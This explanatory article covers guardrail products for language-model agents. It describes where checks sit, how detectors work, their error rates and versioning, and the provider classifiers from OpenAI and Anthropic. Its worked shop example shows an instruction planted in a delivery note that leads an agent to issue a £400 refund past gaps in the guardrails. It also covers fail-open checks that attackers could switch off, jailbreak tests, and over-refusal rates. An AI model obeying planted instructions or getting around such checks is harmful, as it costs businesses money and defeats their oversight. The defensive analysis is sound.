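# Guardrail and firewall products for language models, and how their rule sets are versioned and updated

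## What a guardrail product checks and what its rule set contains

A guardrail automatically checks what goes into and comes out of a large language model (LLM). Companies add guardrails because training does not reliably keep a model from repeating private data, going off topic or obeying instructions that an attacker has planted in a document. If the guardrail finds a problem, it can block the text, change it (by masking a card number, for example) or only log it. Many guarded systems are agents, which are models that can call tools, such as software functions that look up an order or send money, and the guardrail can check those calls too. Some guardrails run inside an application's own code, while others, called LLM firewalls, sit in the network path or gateway in front of the model.

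Every guardrail works from a rule set, which is everything its operator can configure: word lists, written policies, allowed and blocked topics, thresholds, and the action that follows a match. Operators revise these settings often, and a revision that fixes one complaint can easily cause others, so rule sets need versions, as software does.

### Where a check can sit

The user input is the earliest point at which a guardrail can act. For an online shop whose agent handles returns, this input might be a customer's message saying that a kettle arrived broken and asking for a refund. Most messages to the agent are ordinary complaints, but a few are off-topic and a few are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce what its rules forbid.

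The agent then searches the shop's help pages and copies the refund policy into the text it is working from. A check can cover that retrieved document too, because a page that outsiders can write to, such as a product review, may contain a prompt injection, which is text meant to give the model instructions its operator did not intend. Next, the agent proposes a tool call to refund £40 to a certain card, and a check can compare the amount and the card with the order before any money moves. The tool returns a result, perhaps an order record with a free-text delivery note, and an attacker could have planted instructions in that note as well. Finally, the agent writes its answer, where a check might catch another customer's address or a promise the shop never made.

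Products differ in which points they check between user input and final output. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists separate "rails" for user input, retrieved documents, tool calls and their results, and final output, plus a kind that steers the conversation over several turns. As of December 2026, Microsoft's *Guardrails overview* lists four points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The two tool points work only for agents and are in preview. Microsoft's product scans only the points that have a control. In Microsoft's example, an agent has violence detection on user input and output but not on its tools, so content passing between the agent and its tools isn't checked for violence.

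*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Uber that checks only the user's message and the agent's response, not the actions in between. In the kettle case, such a guardrail could stop the agent from announcing a wrong refund but not from issuing it.

A check can do more than block an event. In Kachuee, Htut and colleagues' *MAS-Guard* (2026), a research framework from Oracle, a check can allow the event, return feedback to the agent so that it can correct itself, pause until the user confirms, or block the event. If two checks give different outcomes, the stricter one applies. Pausing to confirm an unusual but possibly genuine refund does much less damage than refusing it.

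### Four kinds of detector

A component called a detector checks the text at each of these points. The four main kinds of detector differ in speed and in what someone must edit to change their behavior.

The simplest detector is a list of words or patterns. A pattern describes a shape of text, such as sixteen digits in a row, and the guardrail acts on any text that matches. The check is fast. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) measured such a step at less than a millisecond. To change what the detector catches, an operator edits the list. But matching words is an unreliable way to detect intent. In *PIDS-Bench*, a test of prompt-injection detectors, Shire and Kim (2026) tried a set of keyword rules that caught only 3.5% of the attacks in an ordinary test set and flagged 23% of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects.

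Embedding similarity compares texts by meaning instead of spelling. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The guardrail stores the lists for example requests, some acceptable and some not, and compares each new request with them. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) measured 35 milliseconds for the embedding step with a small model. This step runs only once per request, regardless of the number of examples. The operator changes the guardrail's behaviour by adding or removing examples, or by adjusting the similarity score required for a match. Pal and colleagues found this design the fastest of the four they compared, but it needed a lot of upkeep. Every agent needed its own set of examples, and the detector performed poorly on requests unlike any of them.

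A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. In the usual procedure, which OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, people label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under some policy, and the classifier learns to distinguish the two groups without ever receiving the policy itself as input. Small classifiers are very quick, and the fastest one that Ahmed and colleagues tested added about 2 milliseconds to the embedding step. Larger ones, which are fine-tuned language models, take longer. Ahmed and colleagues quote 255 milliseconds for Meta's Llama Guard 2, a figure from earlier work on other hardware.

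Changing a classifier requires new examples and retraining, which the vendor usually handles if the detector was bought. The customer also inherits the vendor's balance between missed attacks and false alarms. Slater (2025), in *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models*, tested Llama Guard 4 on 520 adversarial prompts and 520 harmless ones. It caught 92% of the adversarial prompts but also flagged 43% of the harmless ones.

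The newest kind of check uses a language model that reads a policy written in ordinary prose. The guardrail sends the model the policy and the text to judge, and the model returns a verdict. Operators change the guardrail's behaviour by editing the policy. OpenAI reports that updating its safety policies this way takes less time than retraining a classifier, but that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some of its launches.

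The time a guard model takes to reach a verdict depends heavily on how much it writes first. Uber's detector answers "allow" or "block" directly and takes a median of 95 milliseconds on the company's own servers. In *RealGuard* (2026), a guard model that wrote out its reasoning took 792 milliseconds, while one of the same size that reasoned internally took 57.

A model can misapply even a clear policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the larger model had to apply several policies at once and got all of them right on 46.3% of items. The scoring is strict, since one error fails the whole item, but the paper also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

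These timings come from different machines, so small differences between them mean little. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) allows a fairer comparison because it timed several designs on the same robot tasks. Pure rules took almost no time per task. Designs that made one call per check to a fine-tuned model took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and designs that made several calls to a general language model took 7.6 to 22.8 seconds.

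Operators often chain detectors to reduce costs. OpenAI, for example, uses small classifiers to identify content in a sensitive area and passes only that content to its reasoning model. Without such a filter, legitimate users do most of the waiting. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), which put a language-model check on each side of a security-monitoring assistant, found that a blocked request ended after one model call, in about half a second. A request that passed took three sequential calls and 10 to 15 seconds.

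### The rule set and the things that change around it

For the shop, a rule set might hold a pattern for card numbers, a written policy on refunds, a threshold for the injection detector, and a rule that holds any refund above £200 for human review. It would probably also hold an allowlist of what the agent should accept (orders, deliveries, returns) and a blocklist of what it should refuse. Kachuee and colleagues give a fuller inventory for agents, which includes the message formats that each agent accepts, content that must never appear (passwords, personal data), permitted and forbidden topics, the capabilities within each agent's scope, and a table that assigns an action to each kind of violation. They prefer ordinary code to a model's judgement for questions that code can settle, such as whether a message has the right format.

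A guardrail's decisions can change when the operator edits this rule set or when the vendor replaces the detector. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* announced a new classifier for harmful content, with scores recalibrated to reflect how likely a text is to match a category. An operator who moved to the new model but kept a threshold chosen on the old scores would have got different decisions.

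The guarded application also changes, sometimes weekly. Pal and colleagues list updates to an agent's prompts, tools, data sources and supported tasks, any of which can make the rules out of date. If the shop starts selling travel insurance, customers will ask about medical conditions, and a rule set that was right to block that topic before will now block legitimate questions.

Each of the three therefore needs a version, which is a saved state that people can name, compare and restore. If a log entry records only the rule set's version, people cannot use it to explain a decision that changed because the vendor's detector changed. Pinning means making an application call one named version, so that later edits do not affect it. OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page lists the model under a name that moves to newer versions, "omni-moderation-latest", and under a dated one, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26".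 An application that calls the dated name gets stable behavior but misses improvements until someone changes the pin.

### Counting the errors

An operator needs rates to judge whether a new version is better than the old one. The false-block rate is the share of legitimate requests that the guardrail blocks. The miss rate is the share of violating requests that it allows, and the detection rate is one minus the miss rate. Precision is the share of blocks that are correct.

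Suppose the shop's agent receives 1,000,000 requests a month and 0.5% of them violate policy. The guardrail detects 90% of the violating requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the compliant ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Legitimate | 9,950 | 985,050 | 995,000 |
| Total | 14,450 | 985,550 | 1,000,000 |

Of 14,450 blocks, 4,500 are right. That is a precision of 31%, from a guardrail whose detection and false-block rates both sound respectable. The cause is the size of the legitimate group: 1% of 995,000 is more than 90% of 5,000. In general, if *v* is the share of requests that violate policy, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-block rate, then

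precision = *vd* / (*vd* + (1 − *v*)*f*).

Cutting the false-block rate to 0.1% would raise precision to 82%, while catching all 5,000 violations would raise it only to 33%.

Published detectors show the same effect. Shire and Kim calculated that the precision of their best detector falls from 0.893 when one request in ten is an attack to 0.070 when one in a thousand is. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examined a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks attacks above harmless cases; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When 2% of cases were attacks, the detector raised about 12 false alerts for every true one.

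A precision figure means little without the share of harmful prompts in the traffic it was measured on. One classifier in *Reflex-Guard* has a reported precision of 93.6% on a test set where roughly half the prompts were harmful. With its reported detection rate of 94.7% and false-block rate of 5.4%, about 8% of its blocks would be correct in the shop's traffic. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible violation rates, since operators seldom know the true one. It also notes that checking only high-value decisions can raise the share of real attacks among the cases checked. For the shop, that would mean applying the strictest check to refunds rather than to every greeting.

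Each added check raises the chance that a legitimate request is blocked. If a request passes through five checks, each with a 1% false-block rate, and the errors are independent, about 4.9% of legitimate requests will be blocked. Checks on tool results need particular care because, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) notes, a deployment that screens every tool output meets far more harmless outputs than injected ones. A detector should therefore be judged by how much it catches while keeping false alarms very low.

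Most detectors produce a score, and the guardrail blocks whatever scores at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more legitimate requests. When Shire and Kim lowered the threshold of an off-the-shelf detector from 0.5 to 0.002, its detection rate rose from 85.8% to 91.3%, but the share of harmless security-related prompts it flagged also rose, from 21.6% to 32.2%.

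Adjusting the threshold does not always work. Another detector in the same study scored about a third of those harmless prompts at 0.9 or more, in the same range as the attacks. No threshold separates the two groups in that case, so the operator has to change the detector or the rules.

An operator can test a change before it affects customers by running the guardrail in log-only mode, where it records what it would have done but blocks nothing. The gateway software LiteLLM, for example, has a "logging_only" setting for its Microsoft Purview guardrail. Pal and colleagues call this "shadow mode", but that name is more useful for a comparison in which a candidate version runs in log-only mode beside the active one, on the same traffic, and the operator reads the requests on which the two disagree.

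## Checks written into agent code: the OpenAI Agents SDK and other frameworks

Most developers build agents on a framework, a library that sends messages to the model, runs the tools the model calls and returns the results to it. Frameworks have fixed points in that loop where a developer can insert a check. Because the check runs inside the application, it can base its result on application data such as a customer's order or account. But it runs only where the framework calls it, and changing it usually means releasing new code.

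### What each check receives and returns

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a framework for Python and TypeScript, a guardrail is an ordinary function. An input guardrail receives the same input as the agent and returns a true-or-false value, called the tripwire, plus any extra information the developer wants to keep. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails* page for the TypeScript version, the SDK raises an error and stops the run if the tripwire is true. The developer's code then has to catch the error and respond to the user.

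The developer can choose how the function reaches its answer. In OpenAI's running example, a customer-support agent has a guardrail that uses a second, cheaper model to check whether the user wants help with math homework. The tripwire is either triggered or not, so a detector that returns a score such as 0.6 needs a threshold inside the function. The extra information can include the score and the version of the rule, which makes the decision easier to explain later.

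A rule written in code can also contain bugs. The homework example in OpenAI's TypeScript documentation of March 2026 had its condition reversed, and the error was still in the Japanese edition, *ガードレール*, in May. The tripwire fired when the message was *not* about homework, so anyone who copied the example would have blocked ordinary customers and let students' homework requests through. The condition is correct in OpenAI's November 2026 guide, *Guardrails and human review*.

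An output guardrail works the same way on the agent's final answer. In TypeScript, it can also receive the model's full response, in case the final answer alone is not enough for the check.

Tool guardrails belong to a particular tool and run before and after every call to it. They can allow the call, reject it, or raise a tripwire error that ends the run. Rejecting skips the call or replaces the tool's result, and gives the agent a message instead. This is often the most useful option for the shop, because the agent can learn from the message that the refund exceeds the price on the order and try again with the right amount.

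### An unchecked refund

As of November 2026, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Many applications divide the work among agents. For example, a triage agent reads the request and then makes a "handoff", which passes the conversation to a specialist agent. The specialist's own input guardrails do not run in this case, because it is not the first agent.

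Suppose the shop has a triage agent with an input guardrail against jailbreaks, and a refunds agent with an input guardrail against suspicious claims and an output guardrail against leaking personal data. Neither agent's tools have guardrails.

1. A customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived broken. The jailbreak check passes the message, correctly.
2. The triage agent hands the conversation to the refunds agent. The check for suspicious claims does not run, because the refunds agent is not first in the chain.
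3. The refunds agent looks up the order. Someone has planted an instruction in the delivery note to refund £400, and the note goes straight to the model.
4. The refunds agent calls the payment tool with £400, and the money leaves.
5. The agent writes that the refund is on its way. The output guardrail finds no personal data and passes the answer.

Every check that ran gave the correct result. The developer could reasonably have believed that the refunds agent was protected, since the code attaches guardrails to both its input and its output. For such workflows, OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect, which here means a tool guardrail on the payment tool that compares the amount with the order.

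Tool guardrails apply only to function tools, the ones developers write themselves. They do not cover handoffs or OpenAI's hosted tools, which the *Guardrails* page for the Python version lists as web search, file search, code interpreter, image generation and tools reached through a hosted connection. They also do not cover the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, operating a computer and applying patches. If a developer turns an agent into a tool for another agent, they currently cannot attach a tool guardrail to it directly, but they can guard the function tools inside it.

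Filters attached to a model leave a similar gap when they check only the model's own input and output. AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* uses hooks in an agent framework to send tool traffic to such a filter as well.

### Parallel and blocking checks

By default, an input guardrail starts at the same time as the agent. This saves time, but the agent may use tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) or call a tool before the check finishes. If the check takes 800 milliseconds and the agent requests a payment after 600, the tripwire's error stops the run but doesn't reverse the payment.

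The alternative is a blocking check, which finishes before the agent starts. OpenAI recommends it when starting the agent would be too expensive or too risky. Cost alone often doesn't justify it. In the shop's traffic, the guardrail blocks about 1.4% of requests, so parallel checking wastes at most that share of agent runs, while a blocking check delays all of them. A blocking check is easier to justify when the agent has a tool that can do harm early in the run.

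The default setting is easy to overlook. OpenAI's *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), a worked guide for a fictional private equity firm, keeps it for the topic check on a triage agent that has a tool for writing deal memos. The agent could therefore write a memo before the check rejects the request.

### Waiting for a person

A developer can mark a tool in the SDK as needing approval if a person should decide whether it runs. When the model generates a call to that tool, the SDK records an interruption instead of running the call, and returns the pending call with the saved state of the run. The application shows the call to a reviewer, records the decision and resumes the same run. If no reviewer is available, the application can store the state until one is.

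Approval also works after a handoff and inside an agent that serves as another agent's tool, so it would have stopped the £400 refund if the reviewer had compared the amount with the order. OpenAI also recommends approval for shell commands and sensitive actions on connected services. Tool guardrails do not cover some of these.

Other frameworks offer similar controls. In LangChain, an open-source framework, developers list the tools that need approval. LangChain's *Guardrails* recommends this for transfers of money and deletion of production data. The reviewer can approve the call, edit its arguments or reject it with feedback, according to skills.sh's *langchain-middleware*. For example, a reviewer could correct a refund from £400 to £40 without making the customer start again.

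### The separate OpenAI Guardrails library

OpenAI also publishes a library called OpenAI Guardrails, which is separate from the guardrails in the Agents SDK. It replaces the client an application uses to call a model and checks every call made through it. The operator sets the rules in a JSON file.

As of February 2026, OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes three stages in that file. Preflight checks run before the model call and can mask personal data. Input checks run in parallel with the call, and output checks run on the model's text. The private equity firm's policy uses all three, checking first for personal data and harmful content, then for jailbreaks and off-topic requests, and then for personal data again in the answer. The jailbreak and topic checks each use a small language model with a confidence threshold of 0.7, and the topic check also has a prose description of the assistant's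 purpose.

Unless the file explicitly sets the personal-data check to block, the check masks what it finds and lets the text through. OpenAI also tells developers to add a user's message to the conversation history in their application's code only after the checks have passed, because otherwise a blocked message would go to the model again on every later turn.

The library can also protect an agent built with the SDK. It then applies its prompt-injection check around each tool call and its other checks at the agent's input and output. By default, a violation at a tool call blocks only that call or its result, and the agent continues and can explain the problem to the user. A stricter setting ends the run.

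OpenAI provides a setting for log-only mode that returns the results of every check without raising an error. The library's overview, OpenAI's *Guardrails*, advises developers not to store blocked content. This protects privacy, but an operator who keeps no blocked text cannot later find out which blocks were mistakes.

OpenAI's guide tests the private equity policy on 21 labelled examples, and every check scores 100% on both precision and detection. This is weak evidence because only 13 of the examples count as harmless for the jailbreak check. A check that wrongly flagged 20% of harmless requests would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 13 right. At the shop, wrongly blocking 20% of legitimate requests would mean 199,000 refusals a month.

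### When the check itself fails

A check sometimes cannot run, for example because the model behind it is overloaded or someone mistyped a setting. The system then either lets the request through (failing open) or stops it (failing closed).

The OpenAI Guardrails library fails open by default. If a check cannot run, it returns the same "not triggered" value as a check that ran and found nothing. OpenAI calls this "fail-safe", although it protects the service's availability rather than its security. An optional "fail-secure" mode raises an error instead.

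The case for failing open is strongest for short, random outages. Suppose the shop's check is unavailable for 0.1% of the month, or about 43 minutes, and traffic is evenly spread. Failing closed would turn away about 995 legitimate requests, while failing open would let through about five violating requests, one of which the check might have missed anyway. LangChain's *Custom middleware* also recommends handling errors so that a broken check does not crash the agent.

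But failures are not always short or random. OpenAI gives the example of an invalid model name, which would break the check on every request. In the private equity policy, the jailbreak and topic checks both depend on a model named in the file. If that model disappeared, both checks would stop working while the application seemed to run normally. An attacker who found a way to make a check fail could switch it off at will, so violating requests might be far more common during failures than in ordinary traffic.

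For these reasons, Awesome Copilot's *Agent Safety & Governance*, a set of community guidelines, recommends denying an action whenever a check fails or gives an ambiguous answer. For authorized cybersecurity work, such as testing a client's network, OpenAI likewise advises developers to compare each action an agent proposes with the agreed scope, send doubtful ones to a person, and block the action if the review times out.

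Code can also fail open by accident. One of LangChain's examples prompts a model to label the agent's answer "SAFE" or "UNSAFE" and replaces the answer if the model's reply contains "UNSAFE". If the model returns an empty reply, or a paragraph explaining that it can't decide, the code sends the original answer.

The best choice depends on the action. If the topic check fails on a greeting, letting the message through does the shop almost no harm, while a refund can wait until the payment check is working again. The operator needs to know about the failure in both cases. Mend's *Error handling* describes a similar library that also continues by default but marks the result as a failed execution, so the application can raise an alarm. Counting failed checks separately from blocked messages also keeps operators from mistaking outages for false blocks.

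### Other frameworks

LangChain implements checks as "middleware", code that runs at set points in the agent's loop. A developer can insert it before and after the whole run, before and after each model call, and around each model or tool call. Middleware around a call can run it once, several times or not at all. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* uses this system to run NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's own toolkit, before and after every model call.

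LangChain's built-in check for personal data covers user messages by default, but developers have to turn it on for the agent's answers and tool results. When an answer is streamed to the customer, the check holds back the last 128 characters so that it can catch a card number before part of it appears. If a custom pattern matches text longer than that, the beginning of the text can still leak.

LangChain's sample word filter blocks any message that contains "hack", even inside another word, so a hardware shop that copied it would block questions about hacksaws. It also checks only the first message in the list it receives. If that list holds the whole conversation, the filter doesn't check the customer's later messages.

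In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), the equivalent functions are "callbacks". As of November 2026, Google's *Callbacks* lists points where they can run before and after the agent, each model call and each tool call. If a callback returns nothing, the agent proceeds. If a callback before a model call returns a response, the ADK skips the model and uses that response. A callback after a model or tool call can replace the result. A callback after the agent can only add to the output, so it cannot remove a customer's address from an answer.

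Developers can give the ADK a list of callbacks. Google's *Types of Callbacks* explains that the ADK runs them in order and stops at the first one that returns a result. In Google's example, a policy check comes before a function that logs the request. If the check blocks a request, the logging function never runs, and the operator lacks the records needed to find false blocks.

Google recommends "plugins" rather than callbacks for security rules. A callback belongs to one agent. According to Google's *ADK for TypeScript*, a plugin applies to every agent in the same runner and runs before the agents' own callbacks. A plugin with an input check would have covered the refunds agent as well as the triage agent.

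Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK focuses on tool calls. Its "hooks" are functions that run at events such as a proposed tool call. Anthropic says their uses include blocking, logging, changing inputs and outputs, and requiring human approval. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* lists hooks first in the order of evaluation. *Permissions in SDK*, an unofficial summary from May 2026, lists deny rules next, then the general permission mode, allow rules and finally a callback that the developer supplies.

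Because of that order, a check can be skipped even though it is still in the code. One permission mode approves nearly all tool calls before the developer's callback runs. The TypeScript version prints a warning when a developer combines that mode with a callback, and Anthropic advises moving the check into a hook, which still runs.

Microsoft's Agent Framework also uses middleware. Strathweb's *PII guardrails for .NET applications* (2026) describes a case that separate input and output checks handle badly. An agent has to email a customer, but the developer doesn't want the model's provider to see the address. The middleware encrypts the address before the text reaches the model and decrypts it in the response. Ordinary masking would destroy the address, so the agent couldn't send the email.

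| Framework | Where a check can run | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | First agent's input; last agent's output; before and after function tools | Stop the run; reject a tool call or replace its result |
| LangChain | Before and after the run; before, after and around model calls; around tool calls | Change text; skip or retry a call; end the run; wait for a person |
| Google ADK | Before and after the agent, model calls and tool calls | Skip a step and supply its result; replace a model or tool result |
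| Claude Agent SDK | At events such as a proposed tool call | Deny a call; change inputs or outputs; ask a person |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | On text going to the model and coming back | Mask or encrypt personal data; restore it in the response |

### Versions in a code repository

The rules in these frameworks are code or configuration files, so they don't need a special versioning system. Developers track changes to them with a tool such as Git and release them with the application. To restore an old rule, they release the old code again.

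OpenAI's guide for the private equity firm keeps the policy in its own repository, separate from the applications. The repository contains the JSON file, a readable description of the policy, and a package version number, 0.1.0. Each application installs the package, and the guide recommends automatically testing every policy change before deployment.

The example's installation command does not pin a version, though. It names the repository but no release, so an application gets whatever is on the main branch at the time of installation. Two applications installed a week apart could run different rules under the same version number, 0.1.0, if nobody updated the number when the rules changed. Naming a release or a commit in the command would fix this.

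The JSON file also has a "version" field, but it seems to describe the file's format. The field is 1 in both the guide's original policy and a copy with thresholds of 0.95 instead of 0.7, so an operator who logged only that field could not tell the two policies apart.

The package also does not specify which release of the Guardrails library should read the file, and the library contains the code that runs the checks. Log entries therefore need to record the library's release and the name of the judging model as well as the policy's commit.

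Framework updates can also change what an unchanged rule blocks. In the Claude Agent SDK, developers match hooks to tools by name. Anthropic notes that with Claude Code 2.1.314 or later, a hook that matches "Bash", the tool for shell commands, also runs for the Monitor tool.

Rules can also change while a saved run waits for approval. If an agent proposes a refund and the shop releases new rules while the refund waits overnight for a reviewer, the run may resume under the new rules. Storing the rule version with the saved state would let the application detect the change and check the refund again.

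Automatic tuning needs the same records. OpenAI's guide includes a program that tests the policy, adjusts its thresholds and saves the new file if the results improve. The guide's jailbreak test set has eight attacks and eight harmless requests, so one changed decision moves the measured rate for either group by 12.5 percentage points. A threshold fitted to so few examples deserves at least as much review as one edited by hand.

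Keeping rules in the code also determines who can change them. Arcjet, a security vendor, presents this as the main difference from its own product in a comparison based on OpenAI's September 2026 documentation. Developers edit the SDK's guardrails in the agent's code, whereas a security team can change Arcjet's policies from a console. The difference is real, though Arcjet has an obvious interest in the comparison. A team that discovers a new attack may not want to wait for the next release of every application.

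## Filters that model providers run themselves: OpenAI and Anthropic

When a model provider updates a filter on its own servers, every application that uses it gets the new rules without a code release. But customers cannot edit those rules and may not know when they change. OpenAI's moderation endpoint returns scores that customers can use to decide what to block, while Anthropic's classifiers block content automatically.

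### Scores from OpenAI's moderation endpoint

OpenAI's free moderation endpoint takes text or an image and returns results for 13 categories of harm, such as harassment, self-harm and violence. According to OpenAI's *Moderation*, each category has a true-or-false flag and a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more confidence that the content belongs in that category. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the model flags it only for violence.

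The result does not include the score at which the model flags a category. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer asks OpenAI to publish these cutoffs because customers have to guess them.

The categories may not suit a particular business. The violence category includes physical injury, so an ordinary complaint that a kettle burst and scalded a customer's hand could get a high score. The shop can't redefine the category, but it can set its own threshold or ignore the score. OpenAI recommends using scores as signals for an application's own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block.

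Seven of the categories, including harassment and sexual content involving minors, work only on text. An image without text scores 0 on all seven, even if it is harmful.

An application can also request scores together with a model's answer. The model still writes the answer, so the application has to read the scores before showing it. If the answer is streamed, the scores arrive only after the full answer, which the customer may already have read. If moderation fails, the application receives an error instead of scores, and code that checks only for a flag could let the answer through.

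### When the model behind a threshold changes

OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation endpoint and warns that policies based on the model's scores may need recalibration. This affects applications that call "omni-moderation-latest" rather than the dated model name.

Suppose the shop blocks any message that scores 0.5 or more for violence. The invented scores below show what an upgrade could do.

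| Message | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint about a scalded hand | 0.30, allowed | 0.55, blocked |
| Veiled threat to a delivery driver | 0.60, blocked | 0.45, allowed |
| Open threat to a delivery driver | 0.80, blocked | 0.90, blocked |

The shop has changed nothing, yet it now blocks an injured customer's complaint and lets a veiled threat through. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would let the complaint through but still miss the threat, while lowering it to 0.4 would catch the threat but still block the complaint. Changing the threshold can restore all the old decisions only if the new model scores every previously blocked message higher than every previously allowed one. The shop could check this before switching by running a saved sample of messages through both models.

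The shop's logs might not reveal the upgrade, because OpenAI's sample result identifies the model only as "omni-moderation-latest".

Pinning a version only delays an upgrade. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that in April 2025 the company gave six months' notice that it would retire its older text-only moderation models. That October it shut down the numbered version, "text-moderation-007", along with "text-moderation-stable" and "text-moderation-latest". An application that still called one of these names, and let content through when the call failed, would have been left with no moderation.

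### From a written list to a trained classifier

Anthropic bases its filters on a "constitution", a plain-language list of restricted and permitted content. For chemical weapons, it lists purifying controlled chemicals as restricted and explaining high-school chemistry as permitted. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes these filters, which aim to stop universal jailbreaks, meaning prompting strategies that draw detailed harmful answers to most questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

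The lists become a filter in five steps:

1. A language model trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests writes questions that cover the categories in the constitution.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Automated tools translate and rephrase the examples, and a language model adds new attacks based on known types of jailbreak.
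4. The researchers add harmless examples from contractors and train two classifiers, one for the user's input and one for the model's output.
5. They choose thresholds that catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false blocks on test conversations below set limits.

After every token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. This lets users read an answer as the model writes it. In an automated test, the classifier stopped the answer too late in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts.

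To change a rule, Anthropic edits the lists, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers, so no one has to label thousands of real messages first. (Sangfor, a Chinese security company, instead retrains its detector from live traffic.)

The permitted list matters because a classifier trained mainly on what to block will also block harmless requests that look similar. The team's prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team then expanded the permitted list, adjusted the thresholds and used a smaller model for the classifiers. The new system refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than an unguarded model and used 23.7% more compute. It blocked over 95% of test jailbreaks, compared with 14% without classifiers.

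Better training explains only part of the improvement. The prototype covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the later system covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the false-block rate on Claude.ai was about 1.74%. The 0.38-point figure comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents only about 19 extra refusals.

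### The 2026 successor

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers, because some harmful answers look harmless without the question. They replaced the pair with one classifier that reads the question and answer together. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run, so they looked for ways to use it less often.

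The final system first checks all traffic with a "linear probe", a simple calculation on the numbers that the guarded model already produces while it writes. The probe needs almost no extra compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

The team compared four designs. Testers tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. A jailbreak counted as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five.

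| Design | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million test prompts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final design uses about a fortieth as much compute as the classifier that reads every exchange. That figure is relative to the older filter, whereas the 23.7% in the 2025 paper was relative to the compute needed to run the guarded model.

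The evidence on refusals is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the 2025 design had a rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% figure comes from a month in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting in December 2025, and includes correct refusals as well as mistaken ones.

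The final design's jailbreak rate is based on one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the 2025 design's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 on average in that many attempts. If attempts were independent, they would still have had about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate. The final design is probably more robust, but this test alone isn't enough to show that.

### Fable 5 and its fallback model

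Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers. Anthropic said at launch that they screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it and the user got a notice. Anthropic calls this a "fallback".

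A fallback makes a false block less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. Anthropic gave this as its reason for making the rules very broad, and at first it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. Fewer than 5% of sessions included a fallback. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, since a session can contain many requests and the new rules covered more subjects.

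Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research at launch, then reversed the policy a day later after a backlash. Anthropic's documentation now lists developing competing AI models as a reason for refusal that developers can see.

Anthropic made the first major update to Fable 5's safeguards after Amazon researchers found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite them. The US government responded to the finding with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic does not say by how much.

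In August, Anthropic loosened the biology rules. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the same procedure as the 2025 paper. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about symptoms and lab results became much less likely to trigger a fallback, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model.

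Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests (those with both beneficial and harmful applications), but does not report how many the classifier missed. The 85% therefore shows a large benefit to legitimate users, but not how many more violations, if any, the new classifier misses.

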